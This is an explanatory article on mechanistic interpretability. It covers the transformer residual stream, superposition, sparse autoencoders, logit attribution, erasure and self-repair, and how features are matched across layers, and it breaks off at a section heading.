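# The residual stream and features that span the layers of a language model

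## Transformers, features and sparse dictionaries

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Nearly all are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer processes its input through a fixed series of layers; one of Google's smaller models has 26. For each piece of text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, try to determine what the numbers represent. Because every layer uses the same list, if they find information in it at layer 5, they will want to know whether it is still there at layer 20, and in what form.

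### From text to word scores

A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The transformer then looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one vector (a list of $d$ numbers) for every vocabulary entry. In the small open model Pythia-70M, $d$ is 512, and in Pythia-410M it is 1,024. An activation is any value or vector that the network computes for a particular input. The weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every input.

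Each layer holds two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, by means of several attention heads that work side by side. At position $i$, a head computes a score for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs a weighted sum of what it finds at those positions:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

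The four $W$ matrices are learned weights, $d_h$ is the smaller dimension in which the head works, and softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The block's output is the sum over its heads. The second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, treats each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

$W_1$ maps the vector into a larger space whose coordinates are the neurons. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each neuron separately. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Finally, $W_2$ maps the result back to $d$ numbers.

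Neither block overwrites the vector that it receives. The rule is that the new vector equals the old vector plus the block's output, and engineers call this a residual connection. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, layer $l$ performs two such updates:

$$x^{\mathrm{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x^{l-1}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x^{\mathrm{mid}})$$

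If the vector is $(1, 2)$ and the attention block outputs $(0.5, -1)$, the MLP block starts from $(1.5, 1)$. After any number of layers, the vector is the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added.

The equations leave out one step. Modern transformers normalise the vector on its way into each block, which keeps training stable. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry:

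$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{s}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

Many recent models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Before the learned scaling, the vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ both become roughly $(0.85, 1.13)$. A block therefore receives the direction of the residual-stream vector but not its length. The stream itself keeps its length because the normalised copy only goes into the block.

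After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

### Directions in activation space

One can draw a vector of two numbers as an arrow on a sheet of paper. A residual-stream vector is an arrow too, in a space with hundreds or thousands of axes. Its direction is what remains when one ignores its length, and the usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity:

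$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The dot product $u \cdot v$ multiplies matching entries and sums the results, and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. The vector $u = (3, 4)$ has length 5. Its cosine similarity with $(6, 8)$ is 1, because they point the same way. With $(4, 3)$ it is $24/25 = 0.96$, with the perpendicular vector $(-4, 3)$ it is 0, and with the opposite vector $(-3, -4)$ it is $-1$. Unlike in the plane, two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

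A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the current word being plural. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Suppose "French" has the direction $f = (0.6, 0.8)$ and "plural" has the perpendicular direction $g = (-0.8, 0.6)$. A plural word in a French text might then have the activation $2f + g = (0.4, 2.2)$. Neither coordinate is meaningful alone, but the activation's dot products with $f$ and $g$ are 2 and 1, the strengths of the two features. One row of a weight matrix can compute such a dot product. This is part of why *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes linear representations as the natural format for a network that consists mostly of linear maps.

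The example also shows why inspecting the coordinates of the residual stream one at a time is no use. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the axes have a special status because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Nothing comparable singles out the axes of the residual stream, so a feature may lie in any direction.

How much of a model's content takes this form is an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites two kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers, can detect properties from a model's activations, and researchers can steer the model by adding a direction to its activations, which shifts its behaviour accordingly. Because of the counterexamples it also lists, the survey concludes only that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. Researchers also haven't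 agreed on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit to any. Barez's survey requires that a feature's activation both predict a concept and causally affect the concept's expression.

### More features than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that handles many languages, subjects and programming idioms presumably needs far more than 512 or 1,024 features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, in which an active feature looks like slight activity in others.

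Five features in two dimensions illustrate the mechanism. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are spaced 72 degrees apart round a circle. Neighbouring arrows have a cosine of 0.31, and arrows two steps apart have a cosine of $-0.81$. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the dot products with the five arrows are 1, 0.31, $-0.81$, $-0.81$ and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others. When features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along feature 2. The same procedure then gives 0.31 for feature 2, which is inactive, and zero for all the others, including the two active features. The scheme works as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs, so that such collisions are rare.

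Elhage and colleagues tested this by training small networks to compress a list of synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When the features were active all the time, the network kept only the most important ones, as many as it had dimensions, and represented them at right angles to each other. As the researchers made the features sparser, the network stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more elaborate arrangements. A purely linear network never stored more features than it had dimensions. This shows that superposition can happen, though Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far the result carries over to real models. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this can also happen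 when there are no more features than neurons.

Some features need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, in calendar order. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would not count, since they could be two separate features that occur on the same words. The weekday circle comes much closer to meeting the definition, and interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use it to answer questions such as which day falls two days after Monday.

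The circle may be less continuous than it looks. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the arcs between the days represent anything, such as the time of day. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the weekday activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Seven separate states arranged in a ring fit these results better than a continuous circle does. Describing how the seven states relate to one another still requires the plane, because a single "weekday direction" would not capture those relations.

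### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions from a very large stock, one can try to learn the stock from the activations alone. Neuroscientists and signal-processing engineers worked on this problem, sparse dictionary learning, for decades before anyone applied it to language models. The tool that interpretability researchers now use is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that rebuilds an activation $x$ from a small number of active units:

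$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i v_i$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each of the $M$ hidden units is called a latent. A latent has a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, the direction used to detect it, and a column $v_i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. The latents and their directions form the dictionary, and $M$ is much larger than $d$. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the residual streams of the two Pythia models and forced each latent's two directions to be the same. Later designs usually let them differ.

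Training has to balance accuracy against sparsity. Early SAEs minimised

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. The penalty has an unwanted effect: it pushes every active latent towards zero, including those that ought to be strongly active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced it with the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest encoder values and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, the values $(0.2, 3.1, -0.4, 1.7, 0.9)$ become $(0, 3.1, 0, 1.7, 0)$. Training then needs only the reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses the sparsity directly. Another option, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold, so that the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

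Researchers commonly evaluate an SAE with three numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. Delta loss is how much worse the model's predictions become when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$.

How well an SAE appears to preserve a model's performance depends heavily on the baseline. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream at a single layer, five sixths of the way through the network. Relative to a baseline of setting the stream to zero, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. Yet GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Good scores on sparsity and reconstruction also don't guarantee meaningful latents. An SAE of unlimited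 width could achieve perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 by assigning one latent to every possible activation, without explaining anything.

### Latents and features

Many papers call an SAE's hidden units "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls them "latents" and reserves "feature" for something in the language model itself. The distinction is useful because latents are a product of training the SAE and often match the model's features only loosely, if such features exist at all.

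Some latents are "dead", meaning they never activate, and so match no feature. In Gao's experiments, up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, and 7% were dead in the largest SAE even with countermeasures. In other cases, several latents divide up what looks like one feature. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found separate latents for the apostrophe in "we'll", in "don't" and before a final "s". A circular feature also tends to split into many latents with similar directions.

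Another fault is absorption. A latent for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Anyone using the first latent to detect words that start with S would then miss "short". Latents can also change between training runs. When researchers train the same SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the latents reappear, according to Barez and colleagues. Frequent, clear-cut latents are the most stable.

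SAEs can still be useful despite these problems. In Cunningham's tests, a language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would activate. These predictions were more accurate on average for latents than for neurons or directions found by older statistical methods. The advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the final layer. SAEs may work less well on late layers, or late features may just be harder to describe from the text that activates them.

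### One layer, one dictionary

A standard SAE is trained on activations from one place in the network. Lieberum and colleagues trained a separate residual-stream SAE on each of the 26 layers of the smaller Gemma 2 model they covered. Even at the smallest size, 16,384 latents per SAE, the 26 dictionaries contain about 426,000 latents in total. Each SAE started from its own random weights and received activations only from its own layer, so latent 300 at layer 12 has no particular relation to latent 300 at layer 13.

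The dictionaries for different layers still overlap in content. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released a successor collection for its Gemma 3 models, again with SAEs for every layer, and added some dictionaries that span several layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2* how they first tried to build the multi-layer dictionaries by joining single-layer ones end to end. SAEs at different layers had learned more or less the same concept, so the team had to devise a procedure to screen out duplicate latents. A latent for French text at layer 12 may therefore well have a counterpart at layer 13, but the two dictionaries contain no link between them and don't show whether layer 13 inherited the information or computed it afresh.

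## The residual stream as a running sum

A later layer can inherit information because the residual stream is a sum, from which a block can remove something only by adding its negative. Chaining the update equations from the embedding $x^0$ to the last layer $L$ gives

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}^l$ and $\mathrm{MLP}^l$ stand for the vectors that the two blocks of layer $l$ output on the given input. If one counts each head separately, a model with twelve layers and twelve heads per layer has 157 terms: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The equation is exact for every input. It also holds for models such as Pythia, in which the attention block and the MLP of a layer work in parallel. There the MLP doesn't see what the attention block of its own layer has just added, but both outputs still enter the sum.

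In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built an account of transformers on this sum. They describe the stream as a channel that all layers use to communicate and that does no processing itself.

The residual stream can be computed from all the writes, but the writes can't be recovered from the stream alone. For example, the vector $(3, 4, 0)$ may be an embedding of $(3, 0, 0)$ plus a write of $(0, 4, 0)$, or an embedding of $(3, 4, 0)$ that no block has changed. For this reason, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) ranks the individual writes above the stream in the amount of information they carry.

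The design is older than the transformer. Elhage and colleagues trace it to highway networks and LSTMs, both from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, and to the residual networks that later became standard for images. Veit and colleagues argued in 2016 that a residual image network behaves like an ensemble of shallower networks. A signal can pass through each block or go around it, which gives $2^n$ routes through $n$ blocks, and removing one block leaves half of them intact. Jastrzębski and colleagues (2018) helped to develop a related idea, iterative inference, in which the current vector is an estimate of the answer and each layer improves it a little. On either view, a network should still perform fairly well after losing a single block.

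### Connections between distant layers

A block reads from the stream through a matrix of input weights and writes to it through a matrix of output weights. Take a neuron in an early MLP whose output weights form the vector $c$, and a neuron in a later MLP whose input weights form the vector $w$. When the early neuron has activation $a$, it adds $ac$ to the stream. Leaving normalisation aside, this changes the later neuron's input by $a\,(w \cdot c)$. For whole blocks, the corresponding quantity is the matrix product

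$$W_{\mathrm{in}}^{\mathrm{later}}\; W_{\mathrm{out}}^{\mathrm{earlier}}$$

Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights. The model doesn't store them, but they act as a direct connection between the two blocks, however many layers separate them. If $c = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, a neuron that reads along $(1, 0, 0)$ receives 0.6 for each unit of activation, and a neuron that reads along $(0, 0, 1)$ receives nothing. Blocks can therefore share the stream without affecting each other if they write and read in different subspaces. Attention heads can do this easily, since each usually works in only 64 or 128 of the stream's dimensions.

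Elhage and colleagues found a clear case of such communication in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer copies information about the preceding token into each position. Heads in the second layer, called induction heads, use that information to find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. For example, once a name of several tokens has appeared in a text, an induction head can predict its second token from its first. To find out which heads feed which, the researchers multiplied the relevant weight matrices and compared the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. A software error at first hid some of the connections, but the corrected chart shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a second head in the first layer, which attends to the last several tokens.

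In larger models, too, these products partly predict which units influence which. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed the cosine similarity between the vector an important neuron writes and the weights through which later units read the stream, and separately measured the strength of the influence by intervening on the neuron. The rank correlation between the two was 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model. However, the cosine similarity did not predict whether the influence was positive or negative, and it tracked a unit's overall effect on the answer about as well as it tracked the influence of one unit on another.

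Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, built a connection by hand in a twelve-layer model with GPT-2 small's architecture. Oskin installed an attention head that marks a chosen token and, two layers above it, a neuron that reads the mark. An edit that depended on this neuron took effect only where the chosen token had occurred earlier in the text.

The stream seems narrow for the number of blocks that share it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. They inferred that demand for space in the stream must be high. Oskin's measurements suggest otherwise, at least in a small model, which used only about a quarter of the stream's width, and the same quarter at every depth.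 A random direction could carry a new signal because nothing else in the model read from it.

### Splitting a word's score

Since the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, one can split the logit of any token into one term per block. Suppose the model uses RMSNorm. Let $s$ be the root mean square of the final vector's entries, $\gamma$ the learned scale, and $U_t$ the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. Write $c$ for any term of the sum, whether it is the embedding or a block's output. Then

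$$\mathrm{logit}_t = U_t \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot x^L}{s} = \sum_{c} \frac{(\gamma \odot U_t)\cdot c}{s}$$

Each term on the right is the direct effect of one component on the token's score, and computing these terms is called direct logit attribution. To account for LayerNorm, researchers subtract from each $c$ the mean of its entries and add the constant $U_t \cdot \beta$ to the sum. They can divide the terms further, into heads or single neurons, and they often decompose the difference between the logits of two competing tokens. The logit lens applies the same readout to the whole stream at an intermediate layer.

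The split is exact for a single run of the model, because $s$ is the value the model computed on that input and the terms add up to the logit. Using a term to predict what would happen without the component is only approximate. Every component contributes to the length of the final vector, so removing one changes $s$ and therefore all the other terms. A direct effect also leaves out the component's effect through later blocks.

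As an example of what can go wrong, suppose a feature has the direction $(0, 1, 0)$ and normalisation divides by the vector's length, which differs from the root mean square only by a constant factor.

| Step | Write | Stream | Length | Feature after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $(3, 0, 0)$ | $(3, 0, 0)$ | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | $(0, 4, 0)$ | $(3, 4, 0)$ | 5 | $4/5 = 0.80$ |
| Layer 2 | $(0, 0, 12)$ | $(3, 4, 12)$ | 13 | $4/13 \approx 0.31$ |
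| Layer 3 | $(0, -4, 0)$ | $(3, 0, 12)$ | 12.4 | 0 |

Layer 1 writes the feature. Layer 2 writes in a perpendicular direction, which leaves the feature's entry at 4, but any block that reads the normalised stream now receives less than half as much of the feature. Layer 3 then erases the feature.

Suppose that a token's unembedding row is also $(0, 1, 0)$, so that its logit equals the last column of the table. If the model ended after layer 2, direct logit attribution would assign 0.31 to layer 1 and nothing to layer 2, but removing layer 2 would raise the logit from 0.31 to 0.80. If the model ends after layer 3, attribution assigns 0.32 to layer 1 and $-0.32$ to layer 3. Both terms are correct, but anyone who looked only at layer 1 would conclude that it promotes the token, even though the token's logit is zero.

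### Growth of the stream with depth

The dilution that layer 2 causes in the example also occurs in real models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the length of the residual-stream vector grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. A vector added at layer 5 and left unchanged therefore has about a fifth of its original share in the normalised input at layer 41. Most measured models show long phases of exponential growth, although in some of EleutherAI's models the length falls across some layers. The start-of-text position also behaves differently from other positions.

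The later layers' weights account for at least some of the growth. In GPT-2 XL, the matrices through which attention heads carry information grow at roughly the same rate as the attention blocks' outputs. When MLP blocks receive random vectors of a fixed length, their outputs are also longer at later layers, and grow at the expected rate between layers 30 and 43. The MLP test is less convincing because random vectors activate far more neurons than real text does. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) describes a compatible pattern in which activations in the stream accelerate and become denser over the layers.

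Nobody has established why training produces this growth. One possible reason is that normalisation removes the stream's length from the blocks' input, so they can't easily cancel an earlier vector by writing its negative at the right length. It is easier for them to write new information at a greater length than the old. If so, exact erasure should be difficult, but blocks could still partly cancel earlier vectors.

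### Erasure

Elhage and colleagues saw early signs that some components delete information. They found MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. When such a neuron detects a vector in the stream, it writes roughly the negative of that vector. Some attention heads that mostly attend to their own position appeared to do the same. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this frees space for later layers, and called it memory management.

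Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced one case in detail. They studied a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream, whose layers they numbered from 0. To measure how much of a component's output $b$ is still present in the stream $a$, they used the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means none of it is left. The measure distinguishes erasure from dilution. In the example above, the ratio for layer 1's write is still 1 after layer 2 and drops to 0 after layer 3.

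On 300 samples of training text, the output of one head in layer 0 kept a median ratio of about 1 until the end of layer 1. After the attention block of layer 2, the ratio fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the earlier head's output. Janiak and colleagues then subtracted the earlier head's output from the vectors that the six heads copy, and changed nothing else. The ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal was a response to what the earlier head had written. The removal was imprecise, as one would expect if exact cancellation is difficult. In a quarter of cases the six heads removed less than 70% of the output, and in another quarter they overshot by more than 12%.

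The same head can make direct logit attribution misleading. Its output happens to align with the unembedding rows of a few tokens, including "bottom". Given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and part of this prediction is attributed to the head. Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times. Its attributed contribution barely changed, so it can't have depended much on the prompt. When they did the same to the heads with the highest attributed contributions on their four test prompts, those contributions changed greatly. Across ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61% of the first head's attributed contribution.

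This was one head in one small model, but cancellation on the way to the output is widespread. Oskin split logits into contributions from single neurons and single channels of attention heads in 18 models. At the median, the contributions against the predicted token totalled seven times the net score, so for every unit that remained, about eight units pushed towards the token and seven pushed against it. Oskin attributes most of the opposing contributions to the upkeep of the stream, since about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the vector it receives. They need not come from components that erase specific earlier writes.

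The number of components that seem necessary to explain a prediction depends on how one handles the cancellation. If one adds up absolute contributions, a single prediction rests on between 3,000 and 200,000 components. If one measures contributions against the net total, 53 components carried 90% of a prediction in Oskin's main model. Keeping only eight components and setting every other component at that position to zero was enough to produce the same token. Keeping eight random components did not produce it in any of 115 tests.

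Early writes to the residual stream are preserved least. In the same model, a vector that Oskin added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one added in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. Oskin found that the bottom two layers erase the input token and store it in other directions, which also erases most of an early write.

### How later blocks respond to a change

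Erasure is one case of a more general difficulty. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on the website of Columbia University's computer science department, argues that the sum is of little use to researchers. Adding a vector $v$ to the stream at layer $q$ changes the input to every later block, and so changes the outputs those blocks add to the stream. Ten layers later, the stream is still a sum, but it does not equal its old value plus $v$. Normalisation, attention and the activation functions also make each block's response to the change non-linear.

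The note also points out that one can write a layer's state in a network without residual connections as a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with a weight of one on the latest output and zero on the rest. That comparison understates what the residual stream does, because a weight of zero leaves an earlier layer no direct route to the output. But the main objection, that the sum doesn't predict what a change will do, is sound. Researchers have to run the altered model to find out.

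Researchers usually test a component's effect by ablation, replacing its output with zeros, with its average, or with its output on unrelated text. If nothing else changed, the logit of the correct token would fall by the component's direct effect. It often falls by less, and researchers call the difference self-repair. This happens in the three-layer example if layer 3 writes $-4$ only because it reads a 4, since layer 3 then writes nothing when layer 1 is removed. Layer 1's direct effect was 0.32, but removing it leaves the logit unchanged at zero.

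Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to". When they removed the heads that copy the right name, other heads copied it instead. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing a whole attention layer could also cause another layer to compensate. They also found late MLP layers that lower the score of the most likely token. They saw the effect even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training.

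Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the tests to ordinary text and single heads. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens, replaced each head's output in turn with its output on unrelated text, and computed

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed it, both in this model and in others of various sizes. On average it was incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

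Some of this repair involves no block at all. In Pythia-160M, which runs its attention and MLP blocks in parallel, only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer, and Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair there. They derived the reason. If $s$ is the normalisation factor before the ablation and $s'$ the factor after it, then

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

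If the stream is $(3, 4, 0)$ and a token's unembedding row is $(1, 1, 0)$, the token's logit is $7/5 = 1.4$, of which the write $(0, 4, 0)$ contributes 0.8. Removing this write leaves a stream of $(3, 0, 0)$ and a logit of $3/3 = 1$. The logit falls by 0.4 instead of 0.8 because the model now divides by the stream's new length, 3, instead of 5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that, across many layers, this rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. They consider the figure rough because the underlying ratios are very noisy.

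MLP neurons also help make up for a removed attention head. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Such neurons often opposed the head when it was present and opposed it less after it was removed. Which neurons compensated depended on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

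*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests whether an image model compensates for any disturbance of a given size. It compares ablations with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, and size alone did not explain it.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that iterative inference may explain part of self-repair. If several heads can do the same job, the first one does it and cancels the signal that the job still needs doing. Without that head, the signal persists and a later head responds to it. To test this, they took the stream that the name-copying heads normally read and fed it directly into the backup heads, which then began to copy names. They also note that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have any backup, which is evidence against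 the idea.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything takes over. They had their four models judge statements as true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each model that accounted for just over half of its preference for the right answer. Instead of deleting such a neuron's signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron behaves normally, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at $-1$ it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement. For each later unit $r$, they measured the contribution to the right answer and fitted a line:

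$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The measured contributions followed the line fairly closely, and lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the values in between. A backup that switches on only when the signal is weak would instead have stayed flat at first and risen only after that point. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. With $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$, for example, a counterweight contributes $-1$ in normal operation and 0.5 when the signal is gone. In an ablation study, this increase would look like a rescue, although the unit follows the same rule throughout.

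Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in these experiments. This doesn't contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, because giving a neuron the opposite value doesn't necessarily shorten the stream, as removing a head usually does. The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, so the result may not apply to longer text.

The older picture of dormant backups is still useful. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much each component matters before and after the main heads are removed, and ranks components by the increase. On the name-copying task, removing the top-ranked components after the main heads sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name, so these components do keep the behaviour going. But measurements at only two points can't show whether they switched on or had been responding all along. When Ahmad and colleagues applied their graded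 test to the same task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could reach fitted the linear rule, all as counterweights.

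## When features in two layers count as the same feature

Whether a feature persists across layers depends on what counts as the same feature. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model in which features 1 and 2 are in the stream at five successive layers. Two MLPs combine them into feature 3, which is present at the last three of those layers. If every layer has its own SAE, the dictionaries contain 13 latents in total. To describe the computation with only three features, we need a rule for deciding which latents at different layers represent the same feature.

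### Four criteria

The simplest rule counts an earlier feature $f$ and a later feature $g$ as the same if their vectors point in nearly the same direction, so that their cosine similarity is close to 1. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) relied on this rule in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, where they fitted one dictionary to all layers of BERT, an older Google language model, so that each latent had a single direction across layers. Each latent also has a single direction in the multi-layer SAEs of *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024). *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) starts with separate SAEs and matches their latents by comparing the SAEs' weights.

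Another rule goes by activity: $f$ and $g$ are the same if they are active on the same inputs, whatever their directions. Lindsey and colleagues adopt it for crosscoders, dictionaries whose latents have a separate direction for each layer, and name it as the conceptual difference between their work and Yun's. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, also go by activity. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and computed the correlation between the activations of latents in adjacent layers. They also compared the set $A$ of tokens on which $f$ is active with the corresponding set $B$ for $g$:

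$$\mathrm{Jaccard} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad \mathrm{necessity} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Balcells and colleagues tried cosine similarity too, but early results were not promising. They also objected to it in principle, because the organisation of the stream may change over several layers, so that features with the same meaning no longer share a direction, and because comparing weights ignores the data that pass through the model.

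Researchers can also compare effects, counting $f$ and $g$ as the same feature if strengthening or removing either one changes the later computation in the same way. Testing this requires intervening on the running model. Matching descriptions don't show that two latents have the same effects. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports more than 150 latents in the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 whose descriptions mention coffee. Three of them, at different layers, have the same description, "references to coffee", yet they respond differently to a text about coffee and have different effects when used for steering. Closely correlated latents can also have different descriptions. Balcells and colleagues found a pair with a correlation of 0.99 in which a language model had described the earlier latent as being about padding and the later one as being about flat objects. The earlier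 latent actually responded to the words "pad" and "pads".

The strictest criterion is origin, which requires that the residual connection has carried forward the vector an earlier block wrote. If a later block recomputes the same information, the result is a new feature, even if it has the same direction and is active on the same tokens. Direct logit attribution assumes that what a block writes survives to the end, which Janiak and colleagues call continuity. Their projection ratio can test this assumption, but only if one tracks the ratio through every layer, because it also returns to 1 when one block erases a vector and another writes it again.

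A method can use one criterion in training and another in analysis. Suppose each crosscoder latent reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. If something at layer 10 depends on a latent that reads from layer 1, researchers can "hop back" and attribute the dependence directly to layer 1. This treats the vector at layer 10 as a continuation of the one at layer 1. But training only ensures that activity at layer 1 predicts the vector at layer 10. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the causal account from hopping back probably differs from what happens in the model.

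### Two opposite verdicts

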